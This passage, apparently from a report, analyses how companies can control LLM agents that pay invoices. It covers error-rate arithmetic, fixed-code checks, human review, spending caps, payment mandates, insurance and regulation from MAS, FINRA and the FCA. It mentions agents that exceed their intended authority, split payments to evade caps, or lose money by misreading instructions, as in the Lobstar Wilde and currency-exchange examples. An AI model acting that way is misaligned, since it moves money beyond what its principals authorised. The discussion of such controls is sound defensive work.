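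They doubt that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. They think separate reliability measures matter for high-stakes autonomous work until accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They don't think LLM agents are on track to reach that level, but say they could be wrong.

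The τ-bench figures allow a rough projection on this basis. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate fell to about a quarter in 25 months. At that pace, it would reach 0.19% in 2033. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it fell by almost half in just over four months, and at that pace it would reach 0.19% by late 2028. Neither date is a forecast, because each rests on two models and 26 tasks, and many τ-bench failures would not be wrong payments. But one can't rule out fast progress, and the projected date depends heavily on which models one compares.

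For ordinary payments, the objection may therefore prove right within a few years. A better model still has to pass its own 1,600 trials, but that takes days. The objection is much weaker for very large payments. Even if a future model made only one error in a million payments, the company could not practically confirm that rate from the model's record, because the necessary trials would take longer than any model stays in use. Companies may also respond to better models by giving them larger payments and fewer checks, which increases the loss per error and lowers the break-even rate again.

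### Don't people make mistakes too?

The break-even formula compares the agent with a clerk who never makes mistakes, and no such clerk exists. If clerks get a proportion *h* of payments wrong and their errors cost the same, the company avoids those losses by using the agent:

```
gain per task = b + h x L - p x L
```

The agent is then worth using if *p* is less than *h* + *b*/*L*. With a loss of 1,600 euros per error, an agent that errs 0.5% of the time is worth using if the clerks it replaces err more than about 0.31% of the time. If the clerks also err 0.5% of the time, errors cost the company 80,000 euros a month either way, and the agent saves 30,000 euros of the clerks' time.

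This objection is correct, and it can reverse the conclusion about ordinary payments. The comparison depends on the clerks' error rate as much as the agent's, so a company that tests only the agent cannot make it. General figures for human accuracy help little. Rabanser and colleagues put human accuracy on GAIA at typically over 90%, but a mistake on a research question is quite different from a mistake on an invoice.

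The company can estimate the agent's error rate by rechecking a random sample of past payments against the invoices and orders. It should not rely on complaints, which rarely reveal overpayments. The sample has to be large. If the company rechecks 3,200 payments and finds 10 errors, the estimate is 0.31%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.15% to 0.57%. With a range that wide, the agent could still be clearly better value than the clerks or clearly worse.

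It should also compare whole procedures rather than individuals. If a second clerk reviews every payment, the relevant figure is the error rate after that review. An agent that replaces both clerks has to be compared with the two of them together, although the saving *b* is also larger.

An agent and a clerk with the same error rate can pose different risks. Copies of an agent can repeat one fault across thousands of payments before anyone notices, while a clerk works more slowly and has colleagues with different habits. A clerk would also probably hesitate before sending 2 million euros to a stationery supplier. But none of the three people who handled Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders stopped it.

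A company probably can't show that its clerks meet the 0.00015% limit any more than it can show this for the agent. Rechecking 2 million of their payments would take years, and the company would have hired new clerks by the time it finished. Companies let people make large payments anyway, but they usually limit how much one person can send and require a second signature above a certain amount, so that a single mistake is less likely to lose 2 million euros.

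## Payment controls that limit the damage of an error

Companies rarely let one clerk send 2 million euros alone, and they can restrict an agent in similar ways. The expected loss on each payment has three parts:

```
expected loss = error rate x share of errors not caught x loss per uncaught error
```

A company can therefore make errors rarer, catch more of them before settlement, or cap what each one costs.

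| Control | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Fixed code, not the model, supplies the account number | Fewer errors |
| Fixed code compares each payment with the company's records | Catches errors |
| A person approves each payment | Catches errors |
| The company holds payments before sending them | Leaves more time to catch errors |
| A signed record states what the user authorised | Lets other firms catch payments outside it |
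| Caps apply to each payment and each day | Limits the loss |
| An insurer covers the loss | Moves the loss to someone else |

### Letting fixed code make the payment

In a split design, the model interprets the documents, and ordinary software decides whether to pay. The model has no access to the payment tool. It only fills in a proposal, which fixed code then compares with the company's records. One of Lindner Papier's invoices might go through these steps:

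```
proposal from the model
  supplier: Lindner Papier GmbH    invoice: LP-2291
  order:    PO-1187                amount:  400.00 EUR

checks in fixed code
  1. Supplier on the payee list?         yes, load account ending 7745
  2. Order open, from this supplier?     yes
  3. Goods delivered?                    yes, 20 boxes out of 20
  4. Amount within 1% of the order?      yes, order is for 398.00 EUR
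  5. Invoice still unpaid?               yes
  6. Amount below the cap?               yes, cap is 1,000.00 EUR

result: pay 400.00 EUR to account ending 7745
```

The account number comes from the payee list, so the model can't invent one. If the model misreads the amount as 4,000 euros, the fourth check fails and the invoice goes to a clerk. If it proposes paying the same invoice again a week later, the fifth check fails. The model's output may still vary from run to run, but every proposal has to meet the same conditions.

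Three-way matching, which compares the invoice, order and delivery record, long predates LLMs. It only checks whether the records agree. If an employee orders 200 boxes of paper instead of 20, and Lindner delivers and bills 200, all three records match. A fraud also passes if someone can add a fake supplier to the payee list and create a matching order and delivery record.

Rent, electricity and legal fees often have no purchase order, so the code has less to compare. A tolerance of one percent allows a difference of about 4 euros on Lindner's order but 20,000 euros on an order for 2 million, so the company should also set a fixed maximum, such as 50 euros.

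Strict checks create work. If 15% of 10,000 monthly invoices fail a check and a clerk spends five minutes on each, the total is 125 hours a month. The company will be tempted to loosen the rules, but it should first find out how many of the rejected invoices were wrong.

### Human approval

Human approval means that a person must confirm a payment before it takes effect. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, a clerk catches 90% of the errors, and each review costs 1 euro of the 3 euros that the agent saves:

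```
errors after review           0.5% x 10%       = 0.05%
saving after review           3 - 1            = 2 euros
limit for 1,600-euro loss     2 / 1,600        = 0.125%    passes
limit for 2-million loss      2 / 2,000,000    = 0.0001%   fails
```

The limits are break-even error rates, calculated as before but with the smaller saving. For ordinary payments, review turns a loss of 50,000 euros a month into a gain of 12,000. For payments that could lose 2 million euros, the error rate after review is still 500 times the limit.

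Whether ordinary payments stay within the 0.125% error limit depends on the clerk's attention. If the agent errs 0.5% of the time, the clerk has to catch at least 75% of the errors.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that people may fall short of this. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. The clerk's task is harder in this respect, because only one payment in 200 is wrong. A clerk who also missed 30% of the errors would leave 0.15% of payments wrong, which is above the limit.

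Fleck and Mitroff later found that many of these misses were hasty responses, and that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. A company could copy this by holding each approved payment for an hour so that clerks can withdraw their approval.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) is closer to the problem of supervising an agent. Participants monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report, compared with 97% for those without it. Participants with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though other instruments contradicted it.

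People watching for rare events miss more of them as a session goes on. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and over 25% after that.

These experiments don't establish a catch rate for accounts payable, because none of the participants were approving payments, and a clerk with the invoice open has a clearer task than someone searching a cluttered picture. But a clerk reviewing a good agent's work faces the same conditions that made people miss things, such as rare errors, a usually reliable machine and long sessions. A better agent makes fewer errors, so the clerk may catch a smaller share of them.

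At 30 euros an hour, 1 euro buys two minutes of a clerk's time. At two minutes each, reviewing 10,000 payments a month takes 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs, to find 50 errors. The company could instead review only the payments most likely to be wrong or expensive. Mondaq's commentary recommends pausing for confirmation when a merchant is unusual, an amount is atypical or the payment method is new. This leaves the clerk more time for each payment, but an ordinary-looking error will pass without review.

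The company can measure the share of errors a clerk catches by planting errors among the payments sent for review and using software to block any the clerk approves. If the clerk catches 45 out of 50, the estimate is 90%, and the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may help the clerk stay alert.

A misread amount will look normal even to an attentive clerk if the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of the invoice. The clerk needs to see the original invoice and the order. A second approver adds little protection if both people share a mistaken belief, as the three people who handled Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders did.

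### Caps and delays

The clerk cannot realistically become attentive enough to close a 500-fold gap, so for very large payments the company has to limit the loss instead. Suppose it caps the agent's payments at 10,000 euros, has staff make larger ones, and, as in the earlier example, never recovers 40% of the money it wrongly pays. The average loss per error is then at most 4,000 euros, and the break-even error rate with review is 2/4,000, or 0.05%. With review, the agent's error rate just meets this limit even if every wrong payment is for the full 10,000 euros.

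The payment software or the bank has to enforce the cap, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Knight Capital had a 2-million-dollar limit on an account, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. A 500-dollar cap on each transfer would have prevented Lobstar Wilde from giving away its whole balance, even though the agent misunderstood its balance.

An agent that cannot pay 12,000 euros at once may try two payments of 6,000. The software should therefore limit the total the agent pays on each invoice, and preferably also the total it pays each supplier in a day.

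A cap on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments, so the company also needs a daily cap. This cap has to leave room for normal business. If the agent makes 500 payments each working day and they average 4,000 euros, it pays out 2 million euros a day, and a daily cap below that would stop correct payments. Narrower caps are more useful. For example, the company might allow no more than 20,000 euros a day to accounts that it added or changed in the past month, since it has had little time to discover mistakes in them.

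Small errors can get through all of these limits. Suppose a fault adds 30 euros to every payment, and the average payment is 4,000 euros. The error is 0.75%, which is within the 1% matching tolerance, and the payments stay under both the cap per payment and a daily cap of 2.2 million euros. At 500 payments a day, the company overpays by 15,000 euros a day, or 300,000 euros in a month of 20 working days. To find such a fault, someone has to compare totals, for example by checking whether the company's average payment to each supplier has risen.

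Delaying payments gives staff more time to reverse an error. If the agent schedules every payment for the next working day, a payment it prepares at 2 a.m. on a Sunday waits until staff are at work and can cancel it. The delay usually costs nothing, because most suppliers give customers weeks to pay, and the agent can prepare a payment a day earlier to meet the due date.

A delay helps only if someone uses the time to check the payment. The company could hold a first payment to a new account for three days and ask the supplier to confirm the account number by telephone. It could also notify suppliers of the amounts it is about to pay, although they are less likely to object to an overpayment.

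A train ticket or discounted flight may be gone within minutes, so a low spending cap will do more good than a delay when an agent makes this kind of purchase.

### Mandates: recording what the user authorised

The shop or bank that receives a payment request cannot see the company's own controls. A mandate, the verifiable record of what the user has authorised, lets the shop or bank check the request too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one design for such mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. The Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may make a particular purchase, and the Payment Mandate proves to the payment firms that the agent may pay for it.

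Suppose the company wants an agent to buy printer paper from an online shop. The shop sends the agent a signed list of the items and prices. If an employee is present, the agent passes the final order to a screen, called a Trusted Surface in the protocol, where the employee reads and signs it. This screen must not use an LLM. Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list, so the agent can't use the employee's signature for a different order.

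If nobody will be present to approve the purchase, the employee signs limits in advance, such as "up to 400 euros, from these three shops". AP2 calls this an open mandate. When the agent later finds an order, it uses its own digital key to sign a closed mandate for that order, and sends both mandates. The shop checks that the order fits the limits, and the firm that supplies the card details checks that the payment does too. These checks must run in deterministic code, even at a firm that otherwise uses an LLM to handle the order.

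The protocol also forbids an agent that has presented an open mandate from presenting another unless it receives a rejection. This is meant to stop the agent from placing several different orders on one authorisation. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Version 0.2 uses open and closed mandates instead of the "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate" that many descriptions of AP2 still mention.

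Fourez (2026) announced Mastercard's version, Verifiable Intent, in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. Mastercard developed it with Google. It links the card provider, the user and the agent in a chain of signed credentials, and the shop and the payment network each see only the parts they need. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, writes that the alliance has received both designs as contributions.

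AP2's documentation describes the problem of how a merchant can know that a request reflects what the user really wants, without errors or hallucinations. Mandates only partly solve this because the agent writes their contents after working out what the user wants, and the version 0.2 specification leaves that step out of scope. If an employee asks for "the usual paper" and the agent drafts a mandate for 200 boxes instead of 20, the employee may sign it in a hurry. The order would then pass every check, because the signature is genuine and the order matches the incorrect mandate.

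Limits set in advance can also be too loose. According to a copy of the Verifiable Intent introduction on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, machines can enforce limits on amount, payee and merchant, while product name, brand and colour are separate "descriptive fields". Software can easily check that 380 euros is less than 400, but checking that a product is the paper the employee had in mind is much harder. Mastercard describes translating delegated intent into enforceable limits as the decisive challenge.

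After a mistake, the signed mandates and their receipts show what the user approved and what the merchant and payment firms accepted. If the signed mandate is for 20 boxes and the shop sent 200, the shop is at fault. If the mandate is for 200, the dispute is between the employee and the agent's provider. AP2 does not specify how to resolve that dispute.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

Card networks can go further than a voluntary protocol because they set the conditions for using their cards. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Mondaq's commentary, Visa requires payment agent providers to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

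FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* reports that Visa's core rules also require identity checks and a token that replaces the card number. As of April 2026, Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents. Mastercard dealt with them through products such as Agent Pay, so disputes over its cards depended on rules written with people in mind.

An existing form of human approval for online card payments doesn't suit agents. When a purchase looks suspicious, the card issuer may text the customer a code. FBT Gibbons explains that an agent's purchases tend to look suspicious, because they come from a data centre and involve no typing, and that the agent cannot receive the code. The purchase then fails, even if the customer wanted it.

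Visa's replacement moves the customer's approval earlier. The customer uses a passkey, a login method that often relies on a fingerprint or face scan, and can limit what the agent spends, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Visa writes that every transaction links directly to a verified user and their explicit instruction, "keeping the consumer fully in control". This is too strong, because the link shows who gave the instruction but not that the agent understood it.

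A customer may still dispute a purchase that meets every stated limit, such as the flight with the one-hour connection. Visa requires the provider to keep order confirmations for 120 days, but TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that such records do not show why the agent chose a particular flight. TinyFish also found no specific dispute category for agents' purchases in either network's public guides.

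Card network rules also apply only to payments made on the network. An agent can pay in stablecoins through x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay a website automatically. FBT Gibbons notes that x402 has no procedure for disputing or reversing a payment. A company that relies on card rules for protection should therefore restrict both which payment methods its agent can use and how much it can spend.

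### The Agentic Risk Standard

A company can also insure against losses it can't bear. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of open-source rules for who holds the money while an agent does a job and who pays if the job goes wrong. Some of the researchers work at t54.ai, the startup that publishes the standard's code, so they have an interest in its adoption.

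Fortune (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to exchange 10,000 US dollars for Canadian dollars. The agent misreads the request, places a bet with borrowed money and loses everything. Under the standard, the customer and the agent's provider would first sign an agreement that defines the job and what counts as success. A third party would then hold the provider's fee in escrow until an evaluator has checked the result.

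Escrow protects the fee but not the 10,000 dollars, because the agent needs that money before anyone can check its work. An underwriter, acting as an insurer, estimates the risk to this money and offers to cover it for a premium, and can also require the provider to deposit collateral. In the paper's small example, the customer exchanges 10 dollars, the fee is 2 dollars, the premium is 20 cents and the collateral is 1 dollar.

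| Result | Provider's fee | Customer's lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The provider receives it | None |
| Failure covered by the policy | The customer gets it back | The provider's collateral pays first, then the underwriter, up to the policy's limit |
| Failure without cover | The customer gets it back | The customer bears the loss |

If the customer declines the premium or the provider refuses to deposit collateral, the job can continue only if a person signs a statement accepting the full risk. If the job is covered, the underwriter can approve the release of the money in place of a person. This could work better than approval by a tired clerk, because the underwriter loses money when it approves a bad job.

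Hua and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The typical job involved about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Each simulated customer estimated the risk from 100 past transactions and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. Providers became less willing to take part as the collateral rose.

When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged only its expected cost, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses fell by 61%. When it charged double that, they chose cover for 12.6%, and losses fell by 24%. Requiring collateral also reduced the number of failures by 12% to 23%, because some risky jobs did not go ahead when the provider would not deposit it.

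The 61% overstates the benefit to customers because it leaves out the premiums they paid. If premiums equal the expected cost, customers as a group can expect to get back from the underwriter only what they paid it. They gain only from the providers' collateral, and a real provider would probably raise its fees to compensate.

The underwriter lost $1,412 in that run, which Hua and colleagues take as evidence that it has to charge a markup. Insurers do need a reserve for bad years, but this loss is weak evidence for a markup. The pricing formula gives the underwriter an expected profit of exactly zero, so a modest loss in a single run could easily be chance.

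In a more informative test, Hua and colleagues made the underwriter worse at judging risk. When it mistook every risky job for a safe one, its premiums fell to zero, customers took out cover for 82% of jobs, and it lost $67,483. They conclude that the main obstacle is estimating risk, not moving the money. They also say that their failure rates do not represent real ones. Their average failure rate of 15% is 30 times the error rate of the accounts-payable agent in the earlier examples.

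Insurance would not help with that agent's ordinary payments. Without review, its errors cost an average of 8 euros per payment (0.5% of 1,600 euros), so no underwriter could cover them for less than the 3 euros the agent saves. Insurance is more promising for rare, very large losses. If one payment in a million loses 2 million euros, the expected loss is 2 euros per payment. A premium of 2.50 euros would leave the company 50 cents of its saving and remove the risk of bankruptcy, as long as the underwriter can pay.

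The underwriter would have to know that the error rate is one in a million, which a single company can't establish. An underwriter with 100 such customers might do better. If each makes 120,000 payments a year with the same agent, together they make 3 million payments in three months, which is enough if all of them are error-free and errors are independent.

However, a fault in a shared agent may affect many customers, who will then claim at once. The evaluator could make this worse by accepting bad results as successes. *RAILS* (2026) proposes a separate clearing system whose instructions would trigger outcomes such as refunds and claims, but it too would need reliable evidence of what the customer wanted. Hua and colleagues' simulation assumes that everyone learns the true result of each job and that failures occur independently, so it does not test whether an underwriter would survive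 a fault affecting thousands of insured payments in the same month.

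## What financial supervisors require as the stakes rise

Financial supervisors write proportionality into their rules for banks, insurers and brokers. This is the principle that controls should be stricter where failure would have greater consequences. A company applies it when it checks its agent's payments more closely than its summaries.

There is also an economic case for it. On the earlier figures, wrong summaries cost the company 3,000 euros a year and wrong payments 960,000. A testing programme costing 30,000 euros a year would cost ten times as much as the wrong summaries, but on payments it would pay for itself by preventing about 3% of the losses.

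Supervisors also scale controls to the size of the institution, which can mean lighter controls at banks where an error would do more damage to the bank itself. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US supervisor of national banks, says the latest US guidance on models should be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. This saves small banks some expense, and the failure of a small bank usually does less harm to the financial system. But a wrong payment of 2 million euros, which a large bank could easily absorb, could ruin a very small one. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or unusual activities, which partly addresses this problem.

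### What raises the level of control

In Singapore, the level of control required depends mainly on what an institution uses AI for. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, consulted on AI guidelines in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents.

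The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that basic policies, such as a restriction on entering confidential client information, are enough when poor performance is unlikely to materially harm the institution, its customers or other stakeholders, as in proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes. For more consequential uses, the institution has to assess the risk, considering the potential consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has. Similar factors, severity and scale of autonomy, determine how much a payment agent's errors can cost.

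*Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), which announced MAS's consultation on the draft guidelines, listed impact, complexity and reliance as the factors to assess. Complexity is a less useful guide for payments, since even a simple program can send a large sum to the wrong account.

The US banking agencies' guidance on models, which replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026, does not cover agents. It also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that isn't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. In the design where an LLM proposes a payment and fixed code checks it against the company's records, the guidance therefore covers neither part, because the LLM is too new and the code is too simple. It still covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, even if the bank uses it only for small loans.

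FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, lists risks instead of defining tiers. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or take many steps that are hard to audit. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) quotes the concern about actions beyond the user's "actual or intended scope or authority". The word "intended" matters when instructions are vague. An agent told to "reduce supplier costs" might postpone payment of October's invoices. It may have permission to change payment dates, but the manager never intended it to pay late.

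The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has no separate tiers for agents either. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance links rising risk to AI's move from recommending actions to taking them. It adds that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well with the current regulatory framework".

### One agent, assessed twice

Suppose the accounts-payable department belongs to an insurer in Singapore. Singapore's final guidelines require an inventory that records, among other things, each AI system's approved uses and the people accountable for it. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* describes the more detailed inventory in the draft guidelines, including each system's purpose, data, dependencies, risk rating and validation status.

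A simplified assessment of the agent's two jobs might look like this, with the payer in the wide setting described earlier:

| | Summariser | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Summarise suppliers' emails for a clerk | Pay suppliers' invoices |
| Average loss per error | 5 euros | 1,600 euros |
| Autonomy | A clerk reads every summary | Up to 200 payments an hour, with a human check every 24 hours |
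| Most money at risk between checks | None directly | 48 million euros |
| Risk rating | Low | High |
| Main controls | A policy on confidential information | Testing, human oversight, monitoring and control of changes |
| Person accountable | Accounts-payable manager | Finance director |

The insurer can't reuse the summariser's low rating when it gives the agent access to the payment tool, even though the model is the same in both columns. It has to assess and test the new use.

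The insurer must decide how much testing is enough. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the extent and sophistication of controls should depend on an institution's risk exposure. For ordinary payments, the insurer might reasonably require the 1,600 error-free trials that support an error rate below 0.19%. Change control would mean repeating at least some of those trials whenever the model or its instructions change.

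Both ratings could be wrong. The summariser's is too low if the clerk stops opening the original invoices.

Conversely, a payer in the narrow setting puts at most 20,000 euros at risk between checks. A large insurer could argue that this is not material. That gives the insurer a good reason to keep the agent's limits tight, because tight limits reduce both its possible losses and the controls it has to pay for. But the argument fails if the insurer runs 50 such agents and assesses each one separately. Together they put 1 million euros at risk, and if they use the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

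The guidelines take effect in two phases. The insurer should have its oversight, inventory and risk assessments in place from 7 October 2027, and it has until 7 October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control. For up to a year, it could rate the payer as high-risk without having to meet the testing standards, but if it waited until the deadline, it would still bear any losses in the meantime.

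The insurer would also remain accountable if another company supplied the agent. If the insurer cannot reduce an outside service's risks to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing that service. This could be difficult if the whole department relies on the agent. Keeping enough trained clerks to pay the urgent invoices by hand is a cheaper precaution.

### Records and reproducible output

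FINRA's expectations on records suit nondeterministic agents fairly well because a broker can meet them without getting the same output twice. According to Debevoise, the expectations include logging prompts and outputs, tracking which model version a firm used and when, and having people review the results.

Version tracking depends on the broker knowing which version it used. A broker that runs its own model can save an exact copy. One that uses a model through a provider's interface can record the model's name and the date, but it needs the provider's cooperation to know whether the model behind that name has changed.

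Testing requires a stable error rate, which is a weaker assumption than reproducibility. The US guidance on conventional models includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's estimates with what later happened. A bank could measure an agent's payments in a similar way even if the agent varied from run to run. If the agent errs on 0.1% of payments both in the test and afterwards, the test has predicted the error rate correctly, although nobody could have predicted which payments would go wrong. An unannounced change to the model can alter that rate.

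The UK's Mills Review comes closest to calling for repeatable behaviour. The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises the review as saying that even capable models need robust controls to ensure reliability, consistency, explainability and accountability. "Consistency" could mean identical output for identical input or similar treatment of similar cases, and the second meaning is more useful for payments.

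### Whether the requirements bind

The US model guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. KPMG (2026) explains that they can still criticize a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to a violation of law. The guidance excludes agents, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that they remain subject to the general risk management and governance expectations for banks. A bank that let an agent send $2 million to the wrong account without any limit or review could not defend itself by pointing to the exclusion.

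FINRA's report creates no new rules, but GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* says FINRA's examinations will look at how firms manage AI in practice. For agents, the FINRA report only lists measures that firms "may want to consider" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). These include restricting an agent's access, tracking its actions and limiting its behaviour, according to the consultancy iason.

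The existing rules behind this advice, including those on supervision and recordkeeping, are binding. A broker must be able to show that its written supervisory procedures are reasonably designed. DLA Piper interprets the report to mean that this evidence should include at least some human oversight, modified quality control testing, or both. A broker can therefore reject a particular suggestion, but it then needs another way to show that it supervises the agent.

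MAS describes its guidelines as supervisory expectations. Breaking one is not an offence in itself, but MAS can consider it when judging how risky an institution is. An insurer that depends on its supervisor's confidence will probably treat the expectations much like rules.

The Mills Review makes recommendations to the FCA's board, so it doesn't bind firms. The existing Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty do. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says both will stay unchanged, though the law firm expects clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for their parts of a firm, so a UK bank cannot assign responsibility for a payment to the agent that made it. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, so it would matter if an agent moved a customer's savings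 but has little bearing on an overpayment to a stationery supplier.

### Do agents need their own rules?

Supervisors disagree more about how detailed the rules should be than about whether firms are responsible for their agents. One view is that existing, technology-neutral rules are enough because they focus on results. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* that Norberto de Andrade, an AI policy adviser, argues that regulation should address a technology's effects regardless of its type. Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders supports his argument, because a rule requiring an effective check on large payments would have been as relevant to the three people involved as to an agent.

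Rules specific to agents also need a definition of an agent, and firms could design their systems to fall outside it. If an LLM fills in a payment proposal and fixed code sends the money, a firm might claim that it has no agent because the LLM never calls the payment tool. A rule based on consequences would require the same controls whether or not the system counted as an agent.

The opposing view is that general rules leave too much for each firm to work out. An opinion article in American Banker (2026) argues that the US exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. A general duty to manage risk doesn't tell a bank whether a clerk who approves 500 payments a day provides meaningful oversight. One bank may accept that arrangement, while another may require the clerk to catch at least 75% of planted errors. Both banks can say that a person approves every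 payment, but their error rates could be very different.

More specific guidance could address this without creating a new legal duty, for example by asking firms to measure how many errors their reviewers catch or to enforce spending limits outside the model. MAS has already worked with industry on a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* reports that firms have applied the white paper's framework to payments, with agents executing routine transactions within predefined mandates. Such mandates make limits easier to enforce, though an agent can still choose the wrong payment within them.

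Guidance may not be enough where the law is unclear, as with the US rules on unauthorised transfers. A supervisor can explain how it interprets such a rule, but settling who bears the loss may require a change in the law. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the UK Treasury are considering whether payment rules need to change for agents. The accounts-payable department needs such a change less, because a firm is already clearly responsible for the payments its own systems send.

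The FCA's Mills Review finds the existing framework broadly sound but expects it to come under growing strain as AI becomes more autonomous. It recommends that the FCA monitor the change and adapt. The US agencies said in April 2026 that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance is needed on agents.

Waiting has some merit, because detailed rules can quickly become outdated. For example, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has suggested that requiring a person to approve every agent action might already be impractical. But the US agencies left agents out because the technology is new and changing quickly, which is also a reason banks need help with it. MAS handles this better because its general guidelines already cover agents. An insurer has to assess a payment agent's risks even before MAS decides what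 else to require.

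## Staged deployment: from reading accounts to moving money

A company wants evidence that an agent pays invoices correctly before connecting it to the company's bank account, but some of that evidence comes only from live payments. The usual solution is staged deployment, in which the company expands the agent's permissions step by step and grants each new permission only if the evidence from the previous step supports it.

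### The steps

Firms divide the path differently, but a payment agent would typically go through something like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past cases | Processes old invoices | Staff time |
| Running beside staff | Processes today's invoices, but nobody acts on its output | Staff time |
| Read-only access | Looks up accounts and answers questions | A bad decision by someone who believed the answer |
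| Drafting | Fills in a payment for a clerk to enter | A wrong payment, if the clerk copies the mistake |
| Acting with approval | Sends a payment once a clerk confirms it | A wrong payment, if the clerk misses the mistake |
| Acting alone within caps | Makes small payments to known suppliers | Up to the cap, for every payment before the next check |
| Wider autonomy | Makes larger payments, pays new suppliers or works longer unchecked | Anything up to the new limits |

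An agent that runs beside staff and one with read-only access both read the company's records, but a clerk relies only on what the second reports. Drafting and acting with approval are also easy to confuse. An agent that drafts has no payment tool, so no money moves until a clerk enters the payment at the bank. An agent that acts with approval has the tool, but the software holds each payment until a clerk clicks a button. Clicking takes less thought than typing in a payment, so mistakes probably get through more easily.

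Nothing forces anyone to follow this order. Lobstar Wilde's creator went straight from no access to a wallet containing $50,000.

### Promoting the accounts-payable agent

The company starts by testing the agent on 3,000 old invoices. The agent must see the accounting records only as they stood on the day each invoice arrived, because otherwise it could copy the answer from the later payment in the ledger. The ledger also contains the clerks' own mistakes, so someone has to recheck every invoice on which the agent and the ledger disagree. This test costs little and quickly finds common faults, such as reading "1.250,00" as 1.25, but it can't cover invoice formats that suppliers have only just started using. A sensible condition for moving the agent to the next stage is that the company has explained and fixed every recurring error.

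Next, the agent spends a month processing all 10,000 new invoices beside the clerks, with no access to the payment tool. Suppose they disagree on 80 invoices, and a senior colleague finds that the agent was wrong on 50 and the clerks on 30:

```
agent's error rate                 50 / 10,000     = 0.50%
clerks' error rate                 30 / 10,000     = 0.30%
limit for replacing the clerks     0.30% + 0.19%   = 0.49%
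```

The limit is the clerks' error rate plus the break-even rate for ordinary payments. The agent's error rate exceeds it by a hundredth of a percentage point, a difference far too small to measure with 50 errors. The comparison also overlooks every invoice that the agent and the clerks got wrong in the same way. Still, this step gives the company its clerks' error rate, which few companies know. The agent is also good enough to continue while a clerk still handles every payment.

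With read-only access, the agent answers clerks' questions about balances and due dates. If it reports 90,000 euros in an account that holds 9,000, a clerk may schedule payments that the bank refuses. This stage tests whether the agent finds current data in live systems and reports when it can't find any. The company could check 500 answers and move the agent to the next stage only if it invented none of the figures.

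When the agent starts drafting payments, the company can judge it by how often clerks correct its drafts. If they correct 25 out of 5,000, the agent's error rate appears to be 0.5%. But corrections also fall when clerks stop reading the drafts, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean the agent has improved. Planting errors in some drafts helps show whether clerks are still reading them, and the company could require clerks to catch at least 90% of these errors before it moves the agent to the next stage.

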